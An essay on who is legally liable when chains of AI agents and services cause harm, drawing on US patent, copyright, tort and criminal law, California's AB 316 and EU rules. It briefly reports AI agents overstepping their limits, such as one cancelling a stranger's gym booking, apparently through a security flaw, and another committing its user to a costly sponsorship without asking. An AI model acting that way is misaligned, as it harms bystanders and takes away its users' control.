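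Her approach would treat the two versions of the invoice fraud differently. Suppose a bank tells the model provider that one account has written letters for several invoice frauds, and the provider keeps serving that account. Under the majority's rule, if it applied to fraud, the provider would not be liable. Under Sotomayor's, liability would depend largely on who held the account. A fraudster running his own orchestrator is a single known customer, and a court might infer that a provider that kept serving him meant to help. An office-assistant company's account is more like the connection that Cox sold to a smaller internet provider, because the model provider may be unable to tell which of the assistant's users is the fraudster, though the office-assistant company could probably find out.

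*Cox* did not change vicarious liability in copyright. The Congressional Research Service explains that a company is vicariously liable if it profits directly from an infringement it has the right and ability to supervise, even if it doesn't know about the infringement. The Fourth Circuit had cleared Cox of vicarious liability because subscribers paid a flat monthly fee whatever they did online. The labels showed that subscribers with 20 or more infringement notices paid higher fees for using more data, but the court thought they might just as well have been paying for lawful streaming.

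A model provider that charges by the request earns a little from each fraudulent letter, and a payment provider that takes a percentage earns a share of the stolen money. Both are closer to a direct profit than Cox's flat fee. But in 2007 the Ninth Circuit held, two to one, that credit-card companies were not liable on either theory for processing payments to websites accused of infringement.

### What counts as encouragement

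*Cox* makes liability depend largely on whether a company encouraged the wrong. In *Hikma v. Amarin*, decided on 4 June 2026, the Supreme Court considered what counts as encouragement in patent law. Amarin sold a drug with two approved uses, treating very high levels of a fat in the blood and reducing the risk of heart disease in patients taking statins. Only the second use was still under patent. Hikma sold a generic version with a "skinny label" that omitted the patented use, though doctors could still prescribe the generic for it.

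Amarin argued that Hikma was encouraging them to do so. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Patent Infringement Liability for “Skinny Label” Generic Drugs* (2026), Amarin pointed out that Hikma called its product "generic Vascepa," after Amarin's brand, and quoted sales figures that covered both uses. Hikma also had not warned doctors against the patented use. The Federal Circuit had let the claim proceed because a doctor could plausibly read Hikma's statements as an instruction to infringe.

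The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Fed Circuit Blog (2026) quotes Justice Jackson's distinction between statements "designed to stimulate others" and statements that merely "could stimulate others." Only the first kind can be inducement. Failing to say or do something does not qualify, nor does a truthful description that is normal in the industry.

This distinction matters to tool providers because an agent chooses tools partly by reading the providers' descriptions. If an email tool is described as able to send notices to business contacts, an agent might well pick it to send the false notice. By analogy with *Hikma*, that description would not be inducement, because it is true and nobody wrote it to encourage fraud. Omitting a warning about fraud would not be inducement either. It would be different if the provider promised in the description that recipients could never tell the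 notice from one the supplier had sent.

Proving that a tool is tailored to a wrong is also hard. The specialised service described earlier announces changed bank details and collects the payment without asking who the caller is. Although it sounds made for fraud, its provider could argue that it has a substantial lawful use, because honest suppliers also change banks and could use it. Attribution is the more promising argument here because the service performs most of the steps itself. A court might also find evidence of intention in how the company built and sold the service. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, predicts that product design, marketing and internal messages will be important in cases against AI companies.

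Liability may depend largely on how broadly a court defines the service. NVIDIA argued that its toolkit for building language models was a general-purpose platform, like Cox's internet access. As Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* explains, the court looked instead at particular scripts in the toolkit that allegedly found and downloaded a collection of training text containing the plaintiffs' books. It let the contributory infringement claim proceed, though it was ruling only on the plaintiffs' allegations. The Federal Circuit also defined the benefit narrowly in *Travel Sentry*, as opening marked luggage without breaking the lock. A large software company therefore might not be able to shield a dangerous function from liability by selling it with many harmless ones.

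Other AI companies have had mixed results. In August 2026 a federal judge dismissed claims by the *New York Times* and other news publishers that OpenAI and Microsoft had materially contributed to infringement by their users. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026) notes that the publishers had already dropped the theory because of *Cox*, so the judge did not have to decide whether it could have survived. He also refused to let two of the newspapers add new theories against Microsoft.

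Disney and other film studios had done better in May against the makers of Hailuo AI, a program that can produce near-perfect likenesses of their characters. The judge let claims of both direct and secondary infringement go ahead, according to Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026). The studios are also suing the image generator Midjourney, and argue that *Cox* still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement. Midjourney replied in August that the studios had not alleged any "clear" and "affirmative" encouragement, according to MLex's *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims* (2026).

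### The reward for not looking

Critics can fairly say these rules reward a company for staying out of its customers' business. Limelight lost after its engineers helped customers install its service, while NCR won after leaving its merchants to themselves. A model provider that studied how its customers combined its model with other services, and advised them on doing so, might create evidence that it directed them.

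For secondary liability, however, the complaint fits the old rule better than it fits *Cox*. Lower courts used to hold a company liable if it knew about an infringement and materially contributed to it, so ignorance was a defence, and a company that monitored its customers was collecting evidence against itself. Now that knowledge alone is not enough, a provider can monitor its customers without that worry. But copyright law no longer gives it much reason to act on what it finds. Cox was able to act, since it closed the accounts of customers who didn't pay their bills.

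In 1998 Congress tried to give internet companies a reason to cut off repeat infringers. It protected companies from copyright claims if they had a policy of doing so and met other conditions. Justice Sotomayor wrote that the majority had made this protection obsolete, because internet providers no longer face a realistic prospect of secondary liability, regardless of what they know about their users. The majority replied that the 1998 law only created defences and never made anyone liable. Ochoa thinks companies that host other people's material will still want the protection, because they can face direct or vicarious claims, which do not depend on intent.

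Inducing patent infringement does require knowledge, but in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011) the Supreme Court held that wilful blindness can take its place. The defendant must believe that a fact very probably exists and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Carelessness and recklessness are not enough. A model provider would probably not meet this test if it never compared its accounts because the work is expensive, but it might if it deleted an account's records after a bank complained, to avoid finding out more.

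The main reply to the critics is that liability for knowledge alone would push general-purpose services to cut off lawful users. If Cox were liable whenever it kept a connection open after a few notices, it would be safer for Cox to disconnect an entire household or hospital. Ochoa, who prefers Sotomayor's approach, agrees that losing internet access is a disproportionate penalty for alleged copyright infringement.

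A model provider would face the same pressure. Suppose that customers request a million letters about changed bank details in a year, and that 100 of them are for frauds. The provider is certain that some of the letters are fraudulent, but doesn't know which ones. If that knowledge made it liable, its safest choice would be to refuse all million requests, including the 999,900 honest ones.

The reply is weaker once the provider knows about a particular customer. Cox had few options between sending another warning and cutting off the connection. A model provider can refuse one kind of request, or ask for proof that the customer works for the supplier, without restricting the rest of the account. In a 2007 case against Amazon, the Ninth Circuit adopted a rule that suits this situation. A computer service was liable if it knew that specific infringing material was available through its system,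 could take simple measures to prevent further damage, and failed to take them. That rule is hard to reconcile with *Cox*. In April 2026 the Supreme Court told another appeals court to reconsider a decision that had followed the same approach.

Even if the Amazon rule survived and courts extended it to fraud, somebody would have to tell the model provider which customer to investigate. The record labels could do this for Cox because their agent could identify infringing connections by their internet addresses. The firm in the invoice fraud sees only a polite letter that doesn't show which model wrote it. It can trace the message to an email provider and the money to a payment provider, so it would complain to those two companies, and the model provider might never hear of the fraud.

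US trademark law is stricter. Under a 1982 Supreme Court decision, a company is liable if it keeps supplying a customer whom it "knows or has reason to know" is infringing a trademark. Ochoa expects defendants to use *Cox* to attack that standard. The "reason to know" test leaves companies with much less incentive to avoid checking, because never having checked is not by itself a defense. It also restores some of the pressure to turn away honest customers, because a court decides what the company had reason to know only after the harm, when the warning signs are much easier to see.

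## The polluted stream and the divided crime: how tort and criminal law differ from patent law

Most law has no single-entity rule. When Akamai's case reached the Supreme Court in 2014, Akamai's side made this point by comparing patent law with tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence and trespass, and with criminal law. In tort law, if several people each put too little waste into a stream to do harm by itself, but the total does harm, all of them can be liable. In criminal law, under the old judge-made rules, two people who each committed one element of a crime were both guilty as principals, meaning that the law treated each as having committed the crime and not just as a helper.

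In *Limelight v. Akamai*, the justices did not dispute either rule. They explained that the polluters are liable because together they have invaded an interest that the law protects. A landowner downstream is injured no matter whose waste it was. But Akamai had a right only to the full combination of steps, so it had no injury unless a single party was responsible for all of them. The justices also thought it unlikely that Congress had the divided-crime rule in mind when it passed the Patent Act in 1952.

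The firm in the invoice fraud is in the landowner's position. It has lost $40,000 whether one company or four took part. The firm has to show that a particular company was at fault, or knew enough to share the blame, and that this company's conduct helped to cause the loss. It does not have to find a single party that performed every step.

### Fault and cause

Suppose ten factories each release one unit of waste a day, and the fish die at eight units. A claimant normally must prove that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. Each factory could truthfully reply that the other nine would have killed the fish anyway. The stream rule prevents all ten from using that argument to avoid liability.

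Causation works differently in the invoice fraud because each step is necessary. If the payment provider had refused the transfer, the money would have stayed where it was. The search company has a better argument against causation, since the fraudster could have found the same name with another search engine in a minute.

Fault is the bigger obstacle. A factory that knows nine others are using the stream has a reason to treat its own unit of waste as dangerous, but the search company does not know that anyone will add to its answer. The harm also arises differently, because waste poisons a stream once there is enough of it, whereas honest letters do not become a fraud however many there are.

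The polluted stream is a better comparison for harm that builds up when many agents do the same thing. For example, thousands of agents might check a small clinic's booking page every few seconds until it stops working. Each agent's operator adds only a little traffic, but an operator who knows how common such agents are could be careless in letting one check so often.

### Concerted wrongdoing

US courts often rely on the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. Its section 876, which the Appellate Court of Illinois' *Woods v. Cole* sets out in full, makes a person liable for harm resulting from someone else's wrongful conduct in any of three situations:

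1. the person commits a wrongful act in concert with the other, or under a common design;
2. the person knows that the other is breaching a duty, and gives substantial assistance or encouragement;
3. the person gives substantial assistance in achieving a wrongful result, and their own conduct, considered separately, is also a breach of duty.

In *Woods*, a group of friends decided to frighten another friend who had fallen asleep on the drive to a farm. Todd Cole and one of the others pointed guns at him and pulled the triggers on empty chambers. A third man then pulled his trigger, and his revolver fired and killed the victim. Under an Illinois statute, a negligent defendant who was less than 25% at fault had to pay only his own share of most of the damages. The court held that this limit did not protect people who acted in concert, because each was liable "as if there were but one actor."

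The dissenting judge, Justice Cook, objected with one of the Restatement's own examples. Two hunters carelessly shoot across a road at a deer. One hits the deer and the other hits a traveller. Under the traditional rule both are liable for the traveller's injuries, but Cook saw no reason why a court could not separate what each had done.

People who merely agree to do something lawful together take on much less responsibility. According to LexPlug's summary of the Vermont case *Lussier v. Bessette*, members of a hunting party were not liable when one of them handled his rifle recklessly, because they did not know about it. Cooper (2017) writes in *Liability for Assisting Torts* that a common design requires proof of an agreement, which may be tacit, while liability for assistance requires substantial help given knowingly. English law has a similar rule. In a case against the conservation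 group Sea Shepherd, the UK Supreme Court quoted the trial judge's statement that people may be jointly liable when their "respective shares" in a wrong further a common design.

The four companies in the invoice fraud have no such agreement, though companies can reach one through software. *Operational Agency* describes an antitrust case in which competing landlords allegedly gave private rental data to RealPage, whose program recommended rents. A federal court let the case proceed because handing pricing decisions to the same program could plausibly amount to an unlawful agreement. Twenty-seven landlords later agreed to settle for a total of $141.8 million.

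If there is no agreement, the firm could argue that a company knowingly assisted the fraud. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) shows how difficult that can be. Mexico sued seven gun manufacturers over guns that traffickers bought in the United States and supplied to drug cartels. It alleged that the manufacturers knew which dealers were selling illegally and kept supplying them. The justices unanimously rejected the claim, holding that aiding a crime takes an affirmative act intended to help the crime succeed. A failure to act rarely counts unless the company had a separate duty to act, and routine business that occasionally helps a criminal is unlikely to count either.

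The justices contrasted this with a 1943 case against Direct Sales, a mail-order pharmacy that supplied morphine to a small-town doctor who bought at least 300 times what an average physician needed. The pharmacy gave him discounts on his largest orders and used high-pressure sales methods, even though the Bureau of Narcotics had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a source. A model provider would be in a similar position if one account ordered notices in the names of thousands of suppliers, a bank had complained about it, and the provider's sales team responded with a bulk discount.

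A comment in the *Harvard Law Review* (2025) criticises the Mexico ruling for using the rule about failures to act to widen gun companies' existing protection. It notes that a company has little incentive to prevent harm to others if the harmful activity is profitable. But the ruling helps model providers less than it may seem to. Mexico's basic complaint was that the manufacturers had been careless. It had to allege aiding and abetting only because a federal statute bars most negligence claims against gun companies over criminal misuse, and that statute does not cover AI companies.

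Section 876's third situation is therefore the most promising for the firm, because it does not require the company to have known about the fraud. Suppose the payment provider opened an account in the supplier's name without the identity checks the law required. It would then have breached its own duty and given the fraudster substantial help. The firm would still have to show that the provider owed this duty to a stranger like the firm, and courts are often reluctant to find such a duty when the loss is purely financial.

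### The employer's liability

In *Woods*, Justice Cook distinguished people who act in concert from employers, who can be liable for an employee's wrong without being at fault themselves. A jury can't compare a blameless employer's fault with the employee's, as it could with two wrongdoers, because the employer has none.

For an employer to be vicariously liable, the worker must be an employee, not an independent contractor, and must have committed the wrong within the scope of the job. Yao (2026) explains in *Acting with AI* that the employer remains liable if the employee makes a minor "detour" but not if the employee goes on a "frolic," a substantial departure for the employee's own purposes.

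This rule would not make the honest office-assistant company liable for what the other companies did in the invoice fraud, because the search and email providers are independent businesses that decide how to run their own services. And if those providers have done nothing wrong, they have no liability that could pass to the office-assistant company.

The AI agent cannot literally be the employee, because it is not a legal person. Another problem, according to *AI Agents are not ready*, a paper on the US law of agency, is that the law is designed for one principal and one agent, whereas the companies that train and host a model, the developer of the application and the user all shape what an AI agent does.

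Yao nevertheless applies the employment rules by analogy. In his view, a user who asks for a result and leaves the method to the agent is like someone hiring an independent contractor, and should not automatically be liable for the agent's methods. His example is Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While Heyneman slept, the agent agreed to a 24,000 Swiss franc sponsorship (about $31,000). Yao would look first at whether the developer had let the agent make such a commitment without asking. If an agent abandons the user's goal altogether, he treats it as being on a frolic and holds the developer liable.

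The contractor comparison makes sense for Heyneman, who had no say in how the agent negotiated. The frolic comparison is harder to apply, because employees go on frolics for their own purposes, and the agent in the Australian gym case was still trying to get its user a place in a class. A human assistant who removed a stranger from the waitlist to please the boss could well be acting within the scope of the job.

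Srinivasan argues that the employer rule fails when an orchestrator chooses other companies' agents during a task. In her view, the rule requires someone to have authorised the agent's specific actions, and the chain of authorisation breaks when one company's program hands work to another's. But the rule doesn't require authorisation that specific. A delivery company is liable for its driver's careless left turn, though nobody authorised the turn. The employer's liability stops at the second company because that company is an independent business, and it would stop there even if a human manager had picked the business from a directory.

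Choosing a company at run time makes it harder to check that company before hiring it, so an operator may be liable for negligent hiring if its orchestrator gives work to an agent that nobody has assessed.

### Component parts

Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers answer for defective products. A supplier of parts has a special defence, which the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule*, a model instruction for juries, explains with a quotation from the state's supreme court. The supplier is liable for an injury caused by the finished product in only two situations:

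- the part itself was defective and caused the injury;
- the supplier took part in integrating it into the product, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the injury.

The Tennessee Supreme Court's *Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001) adopted the rule as it appears in a later Restatement. Advocate Magazine's *Appellate Reports and Shorter Takes* adds that the supplier must participate substantially in the integration, and quotes the Restatement's explanation that wider liability would be "unjust and inefficient." Under wider liability, a maker of sound bolts would have to inspect the design of every machine that uses them. The rule can be hard to apply, and Fischer (2002) writes that the cases often appear contradictory. For example, suppliers of raw materials are seldom liable, but under an earlier Restatement a supplier of coffee beans contaminated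 with arsenic would be.

The rule would probably do little for the firm in the invoice fraud. Product liability mainly covers physical injury and damage to property, not stolen money. *Operational Agency* notes that courts often refuse to treat software as a product, although in 2025 a federal judge let a product-liability claim over a chatbot's design go ahead. Even without these obstacles, the firm would have no defective part to sue over, because the search result was accurate and the letter was well written.

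The rule matters more when an agent causes a physical injury. Suppose an inventory service correctly reports that a hospital ward needs 5 cubic metres of oxygen. The office assistant passes the number 5 to an ordering service that expects litres, and the ward receives a thousandth of what it needs. Both services worked as their instructions said. The defect is in the combination, so the component-parts rule protects the providers of the two services and leaves the assistant's developer, which combined them, as the likely defendant.

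Srinivasan objects that the rule assumes fixed components, chosen in advance. If the assistant found the ordering service that morning, its developer never selected that service, and she asks whether the developer still counts as the assembler of a product. In most cases it should. A manufacturer that programs a machine to buy whichever bolts are cheapest that day has chosen to accept any bolt. Similarly, the developer chose to let the assistant connect to untested services and pass numbers between them without checking the units. The answer is less clear for a freely configurable program such as OpenClaw, where the user may have done much of the assembling.

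Her objection is stronger on timing. Courts normally judge whether a product was defective when the manufacturer sold it, and the harmful combination did not exist then. The patient's lawyers would have to argue that an assistant able to make untested combinations was defectively designed from the start. Run-time selection also gives the component suppliers a better defence, because a company that has never heard of the assistant cannot have helped to integrate its service. A model provider whose engineers helped the developer build the ordering process would be more exposed, as Limelight was.

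### Innocent agents

Criminal law deals with the invoice fraud more easily. Under innocent agency, the doctrine that Karshtedt prefers for patents, someone who uses an unknowing person to commit a crime is guilty of it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) illustrates this with an old English case in which a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. Saunders was guilty of murdering the child.

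Krook applies the rule to AI agents that hire people for errands. A terrorist could tell an agent to plan an attack, and the agent could pay one person to buy fertiliser, another to buy a backpack, and others to rent storage space, find out where a major sporting event will be held, and buy tickets. Each errand is legal, and anyone who knew only about their own would be innocent. Agents can already hire people through a website called RentAHuman, where one agent advertised for somebody to meet its user outside a club in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi.

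US law has a similar rule. *Operational Agency* calls AI "the quintessential innocent agent" because it can carry out a crime but cannot have a guilty mind. The fraudster is therefore guilty of the whole fraud whether he runs the orchestrator himself or uses the honest company's assistant. A prosecutor would not need to show that he conditioned a benefit on anyone's performance. If he had a partner who opened the bank account knowing what it was for, the divided-crime rule would make them both principals. The search company also performed one of the steps, but without guilty knowledge.

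Innocent agency does not help assign criminal liability if nobody intended a crime. Krook imagines a user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and later discovers that it has set up an illegal pyramid scheme. The user wanted something lawful, the developer did not foresee the scheme, and the people the agent hired may have known nothing about it.

Krook tries to measure this gap by assessing the liability of four parties (the user, the agent, the developer and a hired person) in five scenarios. In one of the 20 results the party is clearly liable, in ten it would be liable if it had the necessary knowledge, intent or negligence, and in nine it is not liable. These numbers overstate the gap because five of the nine are for the AI agent, which cannot be criminally liable in any scenario. Only four of the 15 results for humans and companies are negative. A user or developer who has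 committed no crime may still have to pay damages for carelessness.

*Operational Agency* proposes using the design of an AI system as evidence about the people behind it. A court would infer what they intended from the goals built into the system, what they could foresee from its predictions, and how careful they were from its safety features. This could work well in negligence cases. If the office assistant's records showed that it had flagged a change of bank details as suspicious and then sent the notice anyway, the firm would have strong evidence that the company's safeguards were poor.

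The proposal is less convincing for crimes that require intent. A developer that built an assistant to finish tasks quickly may have been reckless about fraud, but that doesn't mean it wanted any particular firm to lose money. The proposal also treats a developer as knowing about any risks its system identified. A developer could respond by making the system identify fewer risks, although a court could then treat the missing safety feature as evidence of carelessness.

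Criminal law can also combine knowledge that is divided among people. *Operational Agency* cites a case in which a US appeals court treated the Bank of New England as having the collective knowledge of its employees, because corporations often split information into small pieces. If a fraudster asked one department of a company for the contact and another for the letter, a court might treat the company as knowing about both requests. But the rule applies within one corporation, so it would not combine what the search company knew with what the email company knew.

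### What survives of the patent analogy

Control also suggests responsibility outside patent law, but for a different reason. In *Akamai*, control made somebody else's lawful step count as Limelight's. In a negligence case, the office-assistant company's control over its program matters mainly because it shows that the company could have prevented the loss.

The same is true of conditioning. If the assistant will not send a notice until the user enters a new account number, the company has made one step of the fraud a condition of its service. That suggests the company should have foreseen the risk of a false number, even if the law never treats the user's step as the company's own. Requiring the user to approve each message could count against the company under the patent test, but it would usually help in a negligence case by showing that the company took care.

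A common purpose also matters, and it is easier to prove in tort than under the patent test for a joint enterprise, because Section 876 does not require a shared financial interest or an equal right of control. Cole and his friends had no financial interest in frightening the victim, and it did not matter whether each of them had an equal say.

Tort law does not share patent law's requirement that one party answer for every step. A payment provider can be liable for opening an account carelessly, even though it had nothing to do with the letter. The office-assistant company may have arranged all four steps and still owe nothing if it took reasonable care.

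Something like the single-entity problem can return when a law defines a wrong by who performed a particular act. In copyright, direct liability requires a deliberate act of copying by the defendant. *Operational Agency* argues that this test fails for the user who asked for a market report and got one built on copied material, because the software selected the material and copied it. Legislators could avoid the problem by defining new offences for AI agents by their result, as homicide law does, so that splitting up the steps would not make the offence disappear.

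## California's AB 316 and the European Union's rules for AI supply chains

Three recent laws affect who answers for an AI agent's actions. California's AB 316 bars one argument an AI company might use in court. The EU's AI Act assigns companies duties based on their place in the supply chain. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes software companies pay for some injuries even if they were careful.

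### AB 316

AB 316, which added section 1714.46 to the California Civil Code, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm."

Air Canada tried a version of this argument, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) recounts. The airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and apply for a bereavement discount later. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay $812.02. The committee knew of no defendant who had ever won with this argument, so AB 316 mostly prevents a future problem.

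A plaintiff in California still has to prove every part of the claim, including carelessness and causation in a negligence case. Two business groups worried that courts would read the bill broadly enough to exclude any evidence about how the AI had behaved, even evidence about causation, foreseeability or the fault of others. The legislature amended the bill in September 2025, and the final law expressly lets defendants present evidence on all three.

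Defendants who cannot blame an agent's autonomy may be able to make a similar argument by saying that the harm was unforeseeable. The man whose agent removed a stranger from a gym waitlist could not tell a California court that the agent did it by itself, but he could say that nobody would expect a booking assistant to do such a thing. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) reject that reasoning in *Law at the Speed of AI*. They argue that a person needs to foresee only the kind of harm, not exactly how it will happen, and that agents have already exceeded their instructions often enough for unpredictability to be part of the known risk. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, cite a view more helpful to defendants from the legal scholar A.D. Selbst, that many AI errors are unforeseeable unless people can see how the system reaches its decisions. The gym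 user's case would probably depend on how broadly the court described the harm, because interference with other people's bookings is easier to foresee than the use of a security flaw to cancel one.

On the wording of AB 316, every defendant that developed, modified or used the AI loses the defence. This answers Srinivasan's objection that the statute does not specify which company loses it when three companies' systems interact. The harder problem is that the defendants can all still blame one another. The office-assistant company can say the model provider should have refused to write the letter, the model provider can say the assistant's developer should have checked who the user was, and both can blame the fraudster. The ban may not cover the email provider, because it did not develop, modify or use the agent that sent it the message.

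AB 316 leaves one fewer party to consider than the single-entity rule does, because a company cannot treat its own AI agent as somebody else who performed the missing step. But the law does not attribute one company's steps to another, so the human parties remain separate.

The defrauded firm therefore gains very little from AB 316. Nobody in the invoice fraud needs to claim that the agent acted alone, since it did what the fraudster wanted. The firm could sue the fraudster for fraud, and the office-assistant company for negligence if its checks were poor. Axios notes that negligence is harder to prove while standards for reasonable AI safety are still emerging. California's own suit against OpenAI, filed in November 2026, may help settle what counts as adequate safeguards.

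### Providers and deployers in the AI Act

The AI Act regulates companies before anything has gone wrong. It places the main duties on the provider, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25* defines as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The Act's other main role is the deployer, a confusing name because, as Reed and colleagues point out, it means the organisation that uses the system, not a company that adapts a model and offers it to customers.

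The heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists among its examples software that scores exams, sorts job applications or decides who can get a loan. A general office assistant that writes business letters does not appear to be high-risk.

Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system it did not build if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. An employer who sets up the office assistant to rank job applicants may have changed its purpose in this way without realising it.

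Providers often depend on parts they did not make. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) explains that Article 25(4) covers anyone who supplies tools, services, components or models for a high-risk system. The supplier and the provider must agree in writing on the information and capabilities the provider needs to comply with the Act.

These agreements should help when a supplier knows about a risk and has kept it confidential. Reed and colleagues write that a user may also not learn of a risk because the supplier doesn't know about it, or because it arises only when several companies' technologies interact. Written agreements help much less in these cases, because neither side knows what to disclose.

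The duties in Article 25 do not apply yet. On 27 July 2026, days before most of the high-risk rules were due to start, the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the rules for stand-alone systems, such as software that sorts job applications, now start on 2 December 2027. The law firm VdA gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI built into other products.

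Several other parts of the Act already apply:

- Bans on practices such as social scoring took effect in February 2025.
- Since August 2025, companies that provide general-purpose models have had to give documentation to the businesses that build on them.
- National regulators gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains. Companies must also take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI.
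- Since 2 December 2026, providers have had to mark AI-generated content.

The duty to provide documentation is the most relevant to a pipeline. The documentation would help the office-assistant company understand what its model can and cannot do, but neither company could learn from it that a particular user is lying about who he is.

### Tools chosen during a task

A recruitment agent might find a background-check service mid-task and send it an applicant's details. It is unclear whether Article 25(4) would apply to that service. The rule covers tools "used or integrated" in a high-risk system, and the agent is using this one. But the agent's provider cannot have negotiated a written agreement with a company it had never heard of. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 88*, which reproduces the Act's explanation of the rule, also suggests the rule would not apply. It describes suppliers whose products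 a provider incorporates into its system for purposes such as training and testing a model, which sounds like work done before the system goes on sale.

The broader reading seems better, because otherwise a provider could avoid having to sign agreements with suppliers by letting its agent choose them. It would put most of the burden on the agent's provider, which would have to limit the agent to tools whose suppliers had already agreed to terms. A tool's standard terms of use might be enough if they gave the provider the information it needed, but not if they were written mainly to limit the supplier's liability.

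This would remove much of the flexibility that makes agents useful, at least for high-risk work. It would also address one of Srinivasan's complaints, that a company deploying an agent may not know which other agents took part.

Like the single-entity rule, the AI Act makes one party responsible for a whole system, including the parts it bought from others. But the Act identifies that party by whose name is on the system or who changed it. A regulator does not need to show that the provider directed or controlled its suppliers.

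This works best when the harmful combination occurs inside one company's system. If the fraudster runs his own orchestrator, none of the four companies that sell him services is the provider of the combination. The Act lets regulators fine companies that break its rules, but it doesn't give victims such as the defrauded firm a claim for compensation, so they have to rely on other laws.

### Software as a product

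The Product Liability Directive does provide compensation, by making manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) defines software as a product, which US courts have often declined to do. The explanatory recitals in the *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) add that this includes AI systems and software that customers use over the internet. Information is not a product, so an inaccurate e-book would not qualify.

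A company that sells an agent under its own brand counts as the manufacturer even if another company built it. So does a company that substantially modifies a product and then sells it. Free and open-source software is exempt if it is not supplied as part of a business, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is responsible for the software's defects.

The directive treats anything integrated into a product or connected with it as a component. This includes "related services," which are digital services the product needs to perform one of its functions, such as live traffic data in a navigation system. If a defective component makes a product defective, the injured person can recover the full loss from the manufacturer of either one, provided the product's manufacturer controlled the connection between the component and the product.

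A manufacturer has control in this sense if it makes the connection, authorises it or consents to it. According to the recitals to the European Union's rules, a manufacturer does not consent merely by making a connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to prohibit others.

In the earlier hospital example, the assistant passed a figure in cubic metres to an ordering service that expected litres. If the error injured a patient, the directive would probably make the assistant's developer liable. Neither the inventory service nor the ordering service was defective, but a court judging the assistant must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with it. Mismatched units are easy to foresee. The patient would not have to prove the developer was careless.

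The answer is less certain if the ordering service was faulty, perhaps because it dropped a zero. The patient could sue the ordering company, since its software is a product. The assistant's developer might argue that it isn't responsible for the connection because it only enabled the agent to find such services. But the agent is the developer's own software, so when it connects to a service that no user chose, it is reasonable to treat the developer as having made the connection. The exception for merely making a connection technically possible seems better suited to a case where a customer buys a smart speaker and links it to a lamp.

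An interchangeable tool may not be a "related service." If the assistant could have used any of fifty ordering services, it did not need this one to perform its function. The service could still be a component because it is software connected to the assistant, but courts will have to decide how far the definition of "component" extends.

The directive largely removes the objection that the harmful combination did not exist when the developer sold the assistant. Manufacturers can usually avoid liability by proving that a defect probably arose later, but not if it came from software or a related service within their control. They keep control of a product for as long as they can update it. Under the recitals, a manufacturer also remains liable for harm caused by unexpected behaviour if it designed the product to be capable of developing such behaviour. This rule can make a company liable, whereas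 AB 316 only stops it from blaming its AI.

The directive is also stricter than California law when others share the fault. A California defendant can use evidence of someone else's fault to argue for a smaller share of the liability. Under the directive, a manufacturer owes the injured person the full amount even if a third party helped cause the damage, for example by hacking into a poorly secured product.

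This is almost the opposite of the single-entity rule. The patient needs to find only one defective product and does not have to show that its manufacturer performed or directed the other steps. But the patient has no claim under the directive if every product was as safe as people were entitled to expect and nobody could have foreseen how the products would interact.

### Evidence and presumptions

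An injured person may not know what happened inside a pipeline. The directive therefore lets a claimant who has presented a plausible case ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The defendant may have to compile new documents, such as a readable account of which tools the agent called. Courts must keep these orders proportionate and protect trade secrets.

A court must presume that a product was defective in any of three situations:

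1. the defendant fails to disclose the evidence;
2. the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage;
3. the damage resulted from an obvious malfunction during ordinary or foreseeable use.

If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage. In technically complex cases where proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. Under the European Union's recitals, the claimant does not have to explain the AI's particular characteristics to show that proof is difficult. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

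The second presumption connects the directive to the AI Act. One example in the recitals is a product that lacks the logging the law requires. A court could therefore presume that a high-risk agent without proper logs is defective, but the Act's logging rules for such systems are among those postponed until at least December 2027.

Disclosure covers only evidence that the defendant has, which is an important limit for pipelines, and the directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. The hospital patient could get the assistant's log from its developer and see that the assistant had sent "5" to a service that takes amounts in litres. If the log did not show what the ordering service did next, the patient might have to sue the ordering service's provider too. However, the three-year deadline for suing starts only when the patient knows, or should know, which company could be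 liable.

### Start date and national laws

The directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December," which would have left products launched on that day covered by neither the old directive nor the new one, so the EU corrected it in May 2026. An agent first sold earlier could also come under the new rules after a substantial update, because the recitals treat a substantially modified product as new.

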